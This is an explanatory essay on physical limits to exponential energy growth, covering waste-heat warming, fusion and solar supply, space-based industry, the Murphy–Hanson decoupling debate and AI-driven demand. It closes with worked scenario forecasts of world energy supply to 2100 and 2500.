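Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated the deuterium figure in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* by multiplying the 33 grams of deuterium in each cubic metre of seawater by the volume of the oceans. Getting that much energy would require plants that fuse deuterium with itself, which is much harder than fusing it with tritium, and then burn the products too. At constant use, the stock would outlast the Sun. It would last 880 years if use grew 2.3% a year, and about 1,900 years at 1%. The oceans'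 deuterium contains 28 million times as much energy as the lithium reserves, but at 2.3% growth it would last less than seven times as long.

### How waste heat warms the Earth

Even useful energy ends up as heat. A car's motion warms the air and the brakes, and a computer turns almost all its electricity into heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, 19 TW comes to 0.037 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, roughly seventy times as much.

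Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, but the Earth intercepts it as a disc, whose area is a quarter of the Earth's surface, and reflects about 30% of it. The Earth therefore absorbs an average of 1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7, or 238 watts per square metre. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back to space.

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero. If people add Q watts per square metre, the average surface temperature must rise from its present 288 kelvin (15°C) to:

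T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼

When Q is small, the warming is about 288 × Q ÷ (4 × 238), or 0.3°C for each watt per square metre of waste heat. Today's waste heat therefore warms the world by about 0.01°C.

The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The IPCC's central estimate is that doubling CO2, which traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the world by 3°C. That is nearly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre, or two and a half times what the formula gives. Balbi and Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, checked the formula against climate simulations of industrial regions emitting 1.2 watts per square metre in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C and the simulations 0.44–0.54°C. The comparison is loose, because winds carry heat away from a region but not from the planet.

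It is easy to get a limit per square metre wrong by a factor of four, because the Earth's surface has four times the area of its disc. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, proposed a limit of 1 watt per square metre and equated it with 127 TW, which energy use would reach within a century at 2% growth. That total uses the area of the disc. Using the whole surface gives 510 TW, which would take about 170 years to reach.

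### When heat becomes a limit

If energy supply grows 2.3% a year, it rises from 19 TW to 510 TW in ln(510/19) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 145 years. At 1% a year, it takes about 330 years. The table extends this calculation to higher levels of heat from nuclear or fossil energy, leaving out feedbacks.

| Heat added (watts per m²) | Energy use (TW) | Warming | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
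| 1 | 510 | 0.3°C | 145 | 330 |
| 20 | 10,400 | 6°C | 275 | 635 |
| 42 | 21,500 | 12°C | 310 | 705 |
| 172 | 88,000 | 42°C | 370 | 850 |
| 341 (equal to all the sunlight reaching the Earth) | 174,000 | 72°C | 400 | 915 |
| 432 | 220,000 | 85°C (oceans boil) | 410 | 940 |

The temperature changes little for more than a century, then climbs from uncomfortable to lethal in about another century. With feedbacks, warming would reach 6°C about 45 years sooner at 2.3% growth and about 100 years sooner at 1%.

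In *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022), Murphy made this argument for energy use that starts at 18 TW and grows 2.3% a year. He found that energy use would exceed the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, and that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water at about the same time. Energy use would match the Sun's whole output after 1,300 years. He pointed out on Do the Math that a planet generating as much power as the Sun, by fusion or any other means, would have to be hotter than the Sun because it has less surface to radiate from.

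Murphy gives these dates to show that the extrapolation is absurd, and says they are "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". He expects growth to slow because population is likely to level off, fossil fuels were a one-time supply, and the growth rate has already fallen over the past 50 years. He thinks a peak in energy use within decades, followed by decline, is more realistic. The heat calculation is no evidence for that forecast, though it may turn out to be right. The limits set by sunlight and waste heat would allow more than a century of growth, so a peak within decades would have to come from the difficulty of replacing fossil fuels.

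His article also overstates the size of waste heat relative to global warming. He puts waste heat at about 0.1 watts per square metre, a tenth of the Earth's present energy imbalance of about 1. But he divides waste heat by the area of the disc the Earth presents to the Sun, while the imbalance is averaged over the Earth's whole surface, so the true ratio is nearer a thirtieth. At 2.3% annual growth in energy use, the correction delays the date when waste heat would match the present imbalance by about half a century.

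### How much heat is too much

Mullan and Haqq-Misra, and later Balbi and Lingam, asked when waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Mullan and Haqq-Misra set the limit at 12°C of warming, beyond which heat and humidity would stop people in much of the world from cooling themselves by sweating. They updated a 1975 paper by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who assumed 7% growth in energy use and put 1°C of warming at about 2050. Their dates are centuries later, mainly because energy use has grown much more slowly than he assumed.

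| Growth rate | Direct heating becomes important | 12°C, without solar | 12°C, solar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2330 | 2370 | 2430 |
| 2.6% | 2260 | 2290 | 2330 |
| 7% | 2100 | 2120 | 2130 |

Balbi and Lingam chose two warming thresholds. At 6°C of rapid warming, ecological models suggest that the loss of some species would cause the loss of many others until biodiversity collapsed worldwide. At about 42°C of warming, water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere and the planet would start losing its water to space. They conclude that growth of around 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, around 1800 for humanity, so more than 200 of those years have already passed.

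One of their results can't be right as printed. They calculate that a civilisation growing on a habitable planet could reach only 0.85–0.9 on a version of Kardashev's scale before the planet lost its liquid water. That is 320–1,000 TW, or 0.6–2 watts per square metre, which by their own formula warms the planet by less than 1°C. They seem to have entered the limit as a multiple of the sunlight reaching the Earth instead of in watts. Correcting the units raises the level to slightly above 1, and raises the longest possible lifespan at 1% growth from several hundred years to at least 1,200. The 6°C and 42°C thresholds don't depend on this calculation.

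### Why collected sunlight adds less heat

Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up in atoms, so all of it is extra heat. Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone collects it. A solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as:

Q = P × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

Here P is the sunlight the panels absorb, A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth normally reflects (about 0.3), and Aₛ is the fraction the panels reflect. With perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the energy absorbed. With panels that reflect 10%, it is 22%.

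This calculation treats all the absorbed sunlight as useful energy, but real panels turn only about 20% of the light that hits them into electricity. On grassland that reflects 20% of sunlight, a panel that reflects 10% adds half a unit of heat for every unit of electricity. On bright desert sand that reflects 35%, it adds about 1.25 units. A fusion plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 units, and a fission plant adds about 3. Solar power therefore adds about a fifth as much heat as nuclear power on grassland and about half as much in a desert. Wind and hydropower add almost none, because the energy in moving air and water would have become heat anyway.

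Switching to solar power delays the limit by decades at best. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that an all-solar world growing at 2% a year reaches 12°C of warming only 60 years later than a nuclear one. By then, perfectly efficient collectors would cover 40% of the planet, oceans included. With panels like today's, land would run out first. If energy use grew at 2.3% a year, the panels would cover all land within 165 years, when the extra heat would still be around 1 or 2 watts per square metre.

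People could also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. Offsetting 1 watt per square metre means reflecting another 0.4% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. But even blocking all sunlight, which would leave the planet dark, would keep the temperature steady only until waste heat reached the 238 watts per square metre that the Earth now absorbs. At 2.3% growth, that would take about 385 years.

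### Whether growth would get that far

Kopparapu and colleagues answer that energy use may level off long before waste heat matters. They cite research suggesting that well-being stops improving at about 75 gigajoules per person a year. Ten billion people at that level would use 750 EJ a year, which solar panels on 3% of the land could supply. Even 30 billion people would need only 2,250 EJ a year, or 71 TW, less than a hundredth of the rate at which they think direct heating matters.

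The 75 gigajoules is a weak basis for a forecast, because the world average is already about 73, and Americans use 270 and show little sign of wanting less. But the reply also holds for the American figure. Ten billion people using 270 gigajoules each would need 86 TW, which would warm the world by about 0.05°C, or perhaps 0.13°C with feedbacks. To add 1 watt per square metre, they would each have to use six times as much energy as Americans do now.

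Energy use could rise that far if it stopped depending on the number of people, and Nachtrieb and Smith see artificial intelligence as the most likely reason. They report that AI's electricity demand has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years, and calculate that at this rate the oceans would boil in 67 years. However, they apply the 15% to the world's entire energy supply of 633 EJ, while by their own figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's electricity use alone, the oceans would take about 105 years to boil at the same growth rate. They also list reasons the growth may slow, including the cost of electricity and more efficient hardware. A few years of growth in an industry that started very small is a poor basis for a century-long forecast.

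Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, reach a similar view by a different approach. They treat Kardashev's levels as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilisation could collect within a given region of space. Using energy always degrades some of it into waste, so a civilisation running on starlight can approach this limit but never reach it. They compare this limit with ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now, in which energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's to about 17,000 times as much. All ten fall below the limit. In the scenario with the highest energy use, artificial minds spread across the solar system and energy use grows by 1% a year. Balbi and Lingam note that five of the ten scenarios have no growth.

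The scenarios are imaginative exercises, so they show what a slower future might look like, not how likely it is. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors acknowledge a possible bias, since humans and the Earth's biosphere survive in all ten scenarios. Anyone who expects energy use to level off, for whatever reason, accepts that exponential growth will end, so their disagreement with Murphy is mainly about when it ends and whether people would mind.

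### Moving energy use off Earth

The other reply is that growth could continue away from the Earth. According to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), people could move energy-intensive work such as AI data centres into space, where it would run on constant sunlight and radiate its heat away from the Earth. Balbi and Lingam suggest that heavy industry could also move to lifeless planets or moons. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of data centres. Smith, who with a co-author presents solar collection in space as the obvious next step, works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

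The physics allows this, but cooling in space takes large radiators because heat can leave only as radiation. A flat radiator at 60°C emits about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a data centre using 1 GW would need about 0.7 square kilometres of radiator. The energy also has to be used in space, because power beamed down to the Earth becomes heat here.

The pace is a bigger difficulty. If energy use on Earth stopped growing at 510 TW, 145 years from now, continued growth of 2.3% a year would require 12 TW of new capacity in space in the first year. That is well over half of the world's current energy use, and the yearly addition would double every 30 years. A civilisation that waited until heat became a problem before expanding into space would have little time to do so, and Balbi and Lingam leave open whether it could.

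Assuming that growth continues in space also means accepting that supply on Earth must stop growing, and the energy available in space is finite too. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 20 trillion times today's energy use. Growth of 2.3% a year would use all of it in about 1,350 years, and growth of 1% in about 3,100. Mullan and Haqq-Misra, assuming 2.6%, estimated that this would happen in the year 3140. Collecting all of the Sun's output would require surrounding it with a swarm of solar panels. Murphy estimated that a shell 4 millimetres thick, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would take as much material as the Earth contains.

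After that, growth would have to come from other stars, and the speed of light would limit it. For energy supply to grow at a rate r, the radius of the region a civilisation occupies must grow at r/3 a year. At 1%, the edge would have to move faster than light once the radius passed 300 light-years, and at 2.3% once it passed 130. That would happen in about 4,400 years at 1% growth and 1,800 years at 2.3%, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's formula.

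## Putting energy limits into a technology forecast

Some technology forecasts depend on the world using far more energy, while others depend only on getting more output from each unit of energy. Having software do most office work would take little extra energy by the standards of world supply. Growing the economy a hundredfold or building cities on Mars may take a great deal. Before choosing a growth rate, a forecaster should work out how much extra energy and how much extra output per unit of energy a forecast requires.

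Economic output equals energy use multiplied by output per unit of energy, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, applied this to the world from 1965 to 2020. Population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, so output grew by about 3.3%. Energy use grew by 2.07%, and output per unit of energy grew by the remaining 1.2%.

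Suppose a forecast needs the economy to be ten times larger. At those rates, that would take about 72 years, and energy use would rise to 4.3 times its present level. If energy use stayed constant and only output per unit of energy kept growing, it would take about 193 years.

### How fast output is separating from energy

Decoupling means that output grows faster than energy use, or grows while energy use does not. The world has done the first for decades. Murphy estimates that energy use per dollar of output fell by 1.1% a year, close to Abbot and Malani's 1.2%. But a table of commodities in the Chicago paper gives 1.9% for almost the same period, because its figures imply that output grew by nearly 4% a year instead of 3.3%. A forecaster who takes the rate from one output series and the level of output from another will get a date that is decades off.

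Energy use per unit of output has recently fallen a little faster, by about 1.6% a year over the past decade, as world output grew by roughly 3% a year and energy supply by 1.4%. In 2025 alone, it fell by between 1.5% and 2%, depending on whether one uses the Energy Institute's growth rate for energy or the IEA's. Part of the faster pace comes from how energy supply is counted. Under the older substitution method, supply grew by about 1.7% a year over the decade, and energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.4% a year.

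Output growth without growth in energy use is rarer. Between 2015 and 2025, the OECD countries' economies grew while their energy supply shrank slightly. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from industry moving abroad. Imports explain only part of the decoupling in the United States. The world as a whole can't decouple by moving industry abroad, and its energy use has fallen only in economic downturns such as those of 2009 and 2020.

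### Whether output can grow on fixed energy

Murphy accepts that decoupling happens but argues that it has to stop. He imagines that energy use stops growing when half of the economy already needs few physical resources, and that output keeps growing by 2.3% a year. A century later, the economy is ten times larger but uses the same amount of food, energy and materials, which make up only 5% of it, and after two centuries only 0.5%.

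Everything physical would then be almost free, which Murphy finds absurd. People can't do without food and energy, the supply is limited, and one rich person could buy all of it and raise the price. He expects the price to settle at some minimum share of income, after which the rest of the economy can't grow either. In his illustration, the physical part can't fall below a quarter of the economy, so output could at most double after energy use stopped growing. That doubling would take about 30 years at 2.3% annual growth.

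He doesn't expect efficiency gains to help for long. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. In an earlier post, *Can Economic Growth Last?*, he guessed that the whole economy could become about twice as efficient, which would take 70 years at the present rate of improvement of 1% a year.

Murphy presented a version of this argument as a dinner conversation in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, and Robin Hanson replied in *Murphy on Growth Limits*. Hanson used a standard formula from economics, U = Eᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ, where U is what people get out of the economy, E is energy and N is everything else. Suppose a is 0.1, E never grows and N grows by 2.3% a year. U then grows by about 2.1% a year for as long as N keeps growing at that rate. Energy's share of income stays at 10%, so energy never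 becomes free.

The disagreement depends on how easily other things can replace energy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Hanson's formula. If it is above 1, energy's share of income shrinks towards zero, the outcome that Murphy calls absurd. If it is below 1, energy's share rises towards 100% and output hits a ceiling. Murphy could therefore be right that growth would stop, but it would stop because energy had become too expensive, whereas he argues that continued growth would make energy implausibly cheap.

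Abbot and Malani think the record shows plenty of room for substitution. Relative to energy, the world's use of aluminium almost quadrupled over about sixty years, while its use of land and lead fell. This is good evidence that one material can replace another, but weaker evidence that other inputs can replace energy. Aluminium is also an awkward example because smelting it takes so much electricity.

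The economist Noah Smith objected to Murphy's point about buying up all the energy. He wrote that air is vital, limited and free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it, because the price would rise until the buyer had to give up. The comparison is limited, since there is far more air than anyone needs and Murphy's case assumes that energy is scarce. Smith's stronger objection is that economists writing about long-run growth usually mean a few decades, so showing that growth can't last 400 years doesn't refute them.

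Like Murphy, Hanson and Smith don't expect growth to continue forever. Hanson expects steeply diminishing returns to new ideas, and points out that 4% growth for 529 years would make people a billion times better off. Smith expects people eventually to have all they want. So the dispute matters less for a forecast to 2100 than its tone suggests. Even in Murphy's illustration, efficiency doubles output and activities that need few resources double it again. Output could then quadruple on a fixed energy supply, or grow by 1.9% a year until 2100.

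### When heat binds in an economic model

Abbot and Malani also asked when waste heat would stop economic growth. If population stopped growing while income per person and output per unit of energy kept growing at their historical rates, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. By their formula, the Earth would then take more than a thousand years to become uninhabitable, compared with about 300 at Murphy's 2.3%.

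The fuller model makes output depend on labour, equipment, energy and total factor productivity, which covers knowledge, organisation and anything else that makes all the inputs more effective. Productivity grows as people have ideas, but each new idea may be harder to find than the last. The parameter β sets how quickly this difficulty rises, and estimates for different industries range from 0.9 to 7.2. The model assumes that output and the workforce keep growing at their historical rates and calculates how much energy that would take.

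| Assumption about productivity | Time until the heat limit |
|---|---|
| β = 0.9 | Never |
| β = 1, roughly US listed companies | Over 1,000 years |
| Constant growth of 1% a year, the historical rate | About 300 years |
| β = 1.1 | Under 200 years |
| β = 2.5, the median across industries | Under 100 years |

According to the paper's summary, heat either never constrains growth or does so in a few hundred years, but the paper's median estimate for industries is within a century.

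The results vary so widely because energy accounts for only about 2% of output in the model. Making up a 0.1-percentage-point shortfall in annual productivity growth therefore takes about 5 extra percentage points of energy growth. In a real economy, if ideas became harder to find, output would instead grow more slowly, and so would energy use. The dates show how much a forecast of constant output growth depends on new ideas, but they are close to useless for predicting when the heat limit would be reached.

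Models that tie energy to output more tightly don't produce the "never" result. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) extends the historical link between output and primary energy and allows 7°C of total warming from greenhouse gases and waste heat. If output grows by 2% a year, the world reaches that limit within a few centuries at best, even with massive use of fusion. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) assumes that heat damages production and finds that growth lasts only if people do something about the heat.

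### The time to reach a multiple

When a forecast does need more energy, it is useful to calculate how long supply will take to reach some multiple M of its present level. At a growth rate r, that time is ln(M) ÷ ln(1 + r), the same formula used for Kardashev's targets.

| Growth | 10 times today | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% a year | 166 years | 331 years | 497 years |
| 2% a year | 116 years | 233 years | 349 years |
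| 7% a year | 34 years | 68 years | 102 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Doubling every year | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |

The exponential formula works only until supply reaches a limit, and a thousandfold rise, to about 19,000 TW, would exceed every important limit on Earth. Solar power on land couldn't provide that much. Covering all the world's land with 20%-efficient panels, with no gaps between them, would produce about 7,000 TW, and covering it with solar farms like today's would produce only about 800 TW.

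If the 19,000 TW came from fusion or fission on Earth, it would add 37 watts per square metre of heat. The radiation formula used for waste heat gives about 11°C of warming from that, before feedbacks. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that 12,000 TW would warm the Earth by 7°C and 22,000 TW by 12°C, so 19,000 TW would be closer to the higher figure. But Abbot and Malani cite climate simulations in which 10–21% more sunlight, or about 24–50 watts per square metre, sets off a runaway greenhouse, where water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans evaporate. The 37 watts from fusion or fission is in the middle of that range.

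A limit on waste heat splits the forecast into two periods. If people accept at most 1 watt per square metre of waste heat, energy use on Earth can rise to 510 TW, or 27 times today's level. At 7% annual growth, supply reaches that limit in 49 years. Growth at the same rate would produce a thousandfold rise 53 years later, but only if 97% of all energy use happened off the Earth by then. A forecast of a thousandfold rise therefore depends on industry in space, and the growth rate for the second period needs its own justification.

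### A thousandfold by 2031 or by 2177

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a site popular with people who worry about AI, Oliver Habryka asked three forecasters when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as humanity did then. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median date of 2031, while Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 2177. The third, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, had views on AI between theirs.

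These dates are 146 years apart, and neither comes from extending past growth in energy supply. Growth of 2% a year from 2023 would have given a date of about 2372. The date from Erdil, the sceptic, would require average growth of 4.6% a year, more than double the rate since 1965. Kokotajlo's would require supply to double about every ten months from the start.

When a commenter pressed him on this, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect constant growth. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, around 2027. AI far beyond human ability would follow within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more. The commenter had offered him €10,000 if energy use in 2027 was more than 31.6 times its 2023 level, the halfway point on a path of constant growth to 2031. Kokotajlo declined because his median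 forecast for 2027 was the same as the commenter's. His forecast matches the ordinary one until shortly before the predicted surge in energy use, so energy statistics can't test it before then.

Most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil comes from their views on AI. Kokotajlo thought AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs within 4 years, Cotra within 13 and Erdil within 40. Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on models in which computing power largely determines when AGI arrives. Erdil gave such models about an even chance of capturing what mattered. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

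He also distrusted any argument that leads to a wild conclusion, especially the argument for a thousandfold rise in energy. He thought it was easy to tell a persuasive story for or against such a rise, and hard to know how much weight either story deserves. One of the others called this distrust a poor guide to the truth compared with models and debate. They then set the energy question aside and spent nearly all of the three hours on AI.

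In that discussion, Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should allow for projects taking longer than planned when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. This seems to count against his own energy date of 2031, which assumes a series of steps (AGI, then superintelligence, then robots, then power plants). Extending the energy trend gives a date in the 2300s or later.

Readers' replies were mostly about construction. One reader put the chance of a thousandfold rise within 10–20 years below 0.1%. The fastest doubling of world energy use on record took about 18 years, a large power station takes 5–10 years to build, and at a thousand times today's use the known fossil reserves would last less than three months. Collecting the energy in space would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels at 50% efficiency, an area the size of Africa.

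Others answered that this describes industry run by people, and thought large-scale fusion, or even a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, was plausible within five years of AGI if governments allowed it. One pointed out that fruit flies double their mass every two days, so machines built on similar principles might multiply just as fast. A sceptic replied that an AI would still need someone to build the factories that make the tools for the next factories. The sceptic added that even with a complete blueprint for the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project would have needed years of building.

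The argument about fuel is the weakest of these, since the deuterium in seawater would last millions of years even at a thousand times today's energy use. The time needed to roll out fusion is a real obstacle, since even a fleet that doubled every three years from 2035 would reach 1% of present energy use only in the early 2060s. The idea of self-reproducing industry is harder to dismiss, because its supporters have since quantified it.

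AI has advanced faster than Erdil expected. His median scenario had AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and it took less than two. That is a reason to move his date for AGI earlier. It is weaker evidence that power plants will be built faster, and world energy supply has kept growing at its usual rate since 2023.

### How fast automated industry could build

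The argument for very fast growth starts from the fact that factories can make every part of the economy except people. If robots did all the work, an economy could use its output to build more robots, factories and power plants, and would double as quickly as it could copy its equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder (2026) concludes from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

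The estimate is based on input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables show how much equipment and material it takes to produce more equipment and material. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, describes the yearly doubling as the result under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Binder doesn't think scarce raw materials would stop this growth, and he expects countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't.

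According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the number of robots could double within months. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 in 2025, and prices should fall as factories make more of them. As a guide to how fast growth could eventually be, the paper cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can do so in under ten minutes.

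*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* points out that an economy running on solar panels can't grow faster than its panels can generate the energy needed to make new ones. With today's energy payback time of about a year, the fleet would double in ln(2) × 1 year, or a little over eight months, if all of its output went into making new panels. Doubling once a year would use 69% of the output for new panels, leaving 31% for the robots, the factories and everyone else. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, another LessWrong post, made a similar objection about solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

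Payback times will probably fall, since thinner panels need less material. But the comparison with duckweed ignores the limit that payback times set. Duckweed is mostly water, while a solar panel is mostly glass, aluminium and purified silicon, which take a lot of heat or electricity to make.

Starting size matters too. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings if the whole economy doubles at once, but an automated economy would start as a small part of the whole. If the first fully automated industry uses 0.1 TW, reaching 19,000 TW takes 17.5 doublings. If it started in 2028 and doubled every year, it would get there around 2045. Getting there by 2031 would take a doubling every two months, and solar panels would need an energy payback time under three months even if they powered only their own production.

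*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review co-written by Erdil, rates physical limits as very unlikely to block AI-driven explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. That is reasonable for the start of such growth but looks too optimistic about how long it could last. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use kept pace, waste heat would reach 1 watt per square metre of Earth's surface in about 13 years. Growth would then have to move into space or stop using more energy.

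### What data centres use now

AI has had little effect on energy supply so far. Evans and Nam report that data centres used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 2% of the world total. That is an average of 90 GW, or 0.5% of world energy supply. Their use rose by 130 TWh during the year, which was 15% of the growth in electricity demand. Industry, heating and transport together contributed far more.

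Even the present level of data centre electricity demand is uncertain. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives 447 TWh for 2025, little more than half the higher estimate, rising to 565 TWh in 2026. A forecast should take the level and the growth rate from the same count. Comparing the higher estimate for 2025 with the lower one for 2026 would make demand appear to fall by more than a quarter when it is growing rapidly.

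If data centres' energy use grew 20% a year, the rate implied by the higher count, it would reach 18 EJ by 2035, or 3% of today's energy supply, and would equal all of today's supply around 2054. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but their own growth rates, 15% for AI and about 3% for other electricity, give a date nearer 2060. Their starting figure of 1.5% of electricity also seems to cover all data centres, not just AI. In their simulation, which continues those AI growth rates, solar panels cover the world's land by about 2100 and the oceans' deuterium runs out by 2200.

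Costlier electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of human-written training text might all slow the growth in data centres' energy use. New energy sources have tended to slow from exponential to linear growth when they reach around 1% of world supply, and data centres already use half that much. A forecast can cite data centres as the reason for fast growth over the next decade, but it needs more than their growth rate to project energy supply to 2100.

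### Replacing the growth rate with scenarios

A single growth rate hides three separate assumptions, about where the energy comes from, how long the growth lasts and what stops it. Writing those down as a few scenarios takes little more work:

1. State the requirement in terawatts. Say whether it means primary or useful energy, and whether the energy use has to happen on Earth.
2. Write three to five scenarios that differ in kind. Give each one a source of supply, a growth period with a start and an end, and a ceiling.
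3. Check the yearly additions against recent ones. Solar power added an average of about 0.07 TW in 2025, and all sources together have added about 0.25 TW a year over the past decade.
4. Use the time formula separately for each growth period, and stop when supply reaches the ceiling.
5. Give each scenario a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%. Then read off the chance of meeting the requirement by a given year.

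### An example to 2100

Suppose a technology needs world supply to reach 50 TW, about 2.6 times today's level. At a constant 2% a year, that happens in 2074. These four scenarios give very different answers:

| Scenario | Source and growth period | Ceiling | Reaches 50 TW | Supply in 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Fossil fuels stay flat, wind and solar add energy at today's pace; 0.5% a year to 2050 | 22 TW (demand stops growing) | Never | 22 TW | 35% |
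| Steady growth | Solar, wind and nuclear carry on the recent trend; 1.4% a year | 86 TW (ten billion people at the American level) | 2095 | 54 TW | 40% |
| Fast growth | Cheap solar power and storage; 1.4% a year to 2035, then 4% | 185 TW (solar farms like today's on 23% of land) | 2056 | 185 TW | 15% |
| Automated industry | Robots build solar, then nuclear; 0.1 TW in 2040, doubling every year | 510 TW (1 watt per square metre of heat) | 2048 | 510 TW | 10% |

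The weights are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Steady growth gets the most weight because it continues the past decade's trend. Levelling off gets nearly as much, because solar installations have stopped rising for now and electrification reduces the need for primary energy. Fast growth gets less because it would have to add almost 0.9 TW a year from 2035, about 13 times what solar added in 2025. Automated industry starts at a believable size, but it depends on factories that can copy themselves, and nobody has built one.

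With these weights, the chance of reaching 50 TW is 10% by 2048, 25% by 2056 and 65% by 2095. The median date is 2095, 21 years later than under constant 2% growth, but it depends heavily on the weights. Moving 20 percentage points from steady growth to levelling off cuts the chance of reaching 50 TW this century to 45%, which leaves no median date. Giving automated industry more than 50% of the weight brings the median forward to 2048.

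Changing the energy requirement can move the forecast date as much as changing the weights. A forecaster might get 50 TW by scaling up today's primary energy, but a mostly electric economy might do the same work with 35 TW. Using 35 TW moves the median from 2095 to 2069.

The weighted average supply across the scenarios in 2100 is 108 TW, twice the median of 54 TW. Nearly half of that average comes from the scenario with a weight of 10%. An average like this matches none of the scenarios, so it is better to report the median and the chance of passing each threshold.

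### An example to 2500

For a thousandfold rise in the same scenarios, constant 2% growth gives a date of 2374, but does not account for anything that might prevent it. At this scale, the scenarios need an assumption about what happens after each ceiling is reached.

| Scenario | What happens after the ceiling | Reaches 19,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Supply stays at 22 TW | Never |
| Steady growth | Supply reaches 86 TW around 2134 and stays there | Never |
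| Fast growth | Supply reaches 185 TW around 2090, then total use grows by 1.4% a year as industry moves into space | About 2420 |
| Automated industry | Supply reaches 510 TW around 2052, then total use doubles every ten years because building in space is slower | About 2105 |

With the earlier weights, the chance of a thousandfold rise by 2500 is 25%. This estimate depends mostly on the ceilings. Without a ceiling, fast growth would reach a thousandfold rise around 2208, more than two centuries earlier than with one, and automated industry would reach it around 2058.

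A scenario can change course over five centuries, so the weights for 2100 may not apply to 2500. Energy use that levelled off might start growing again. If it stayed at 22 TW until 2200, it would then have to grow by 2.3% a year for 300 years to reach a thousandfold increase by 2500. That is faster than the world's energy use has grown since 1965, and most of the growth would have to happen in space. A forecaster who thinks such a restart is likely should add it as a fifth scenario instead of raising the growth rate in the others.

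The LessWrong dispute can be put in the same table. Kokotajlo's date amounts to giving automated industry more than half the weight, starting it around 2028, and assuming it doubles every few months without pausing at the heat ceiling. Erdil's amounts to a later start and a longer doubling time. Evidence about when AGI arrives would settle only the start date. The doubling time depends on how quickly machines can make more machines, and the first real evidence on that would be a factory that produces most of its own equipment.
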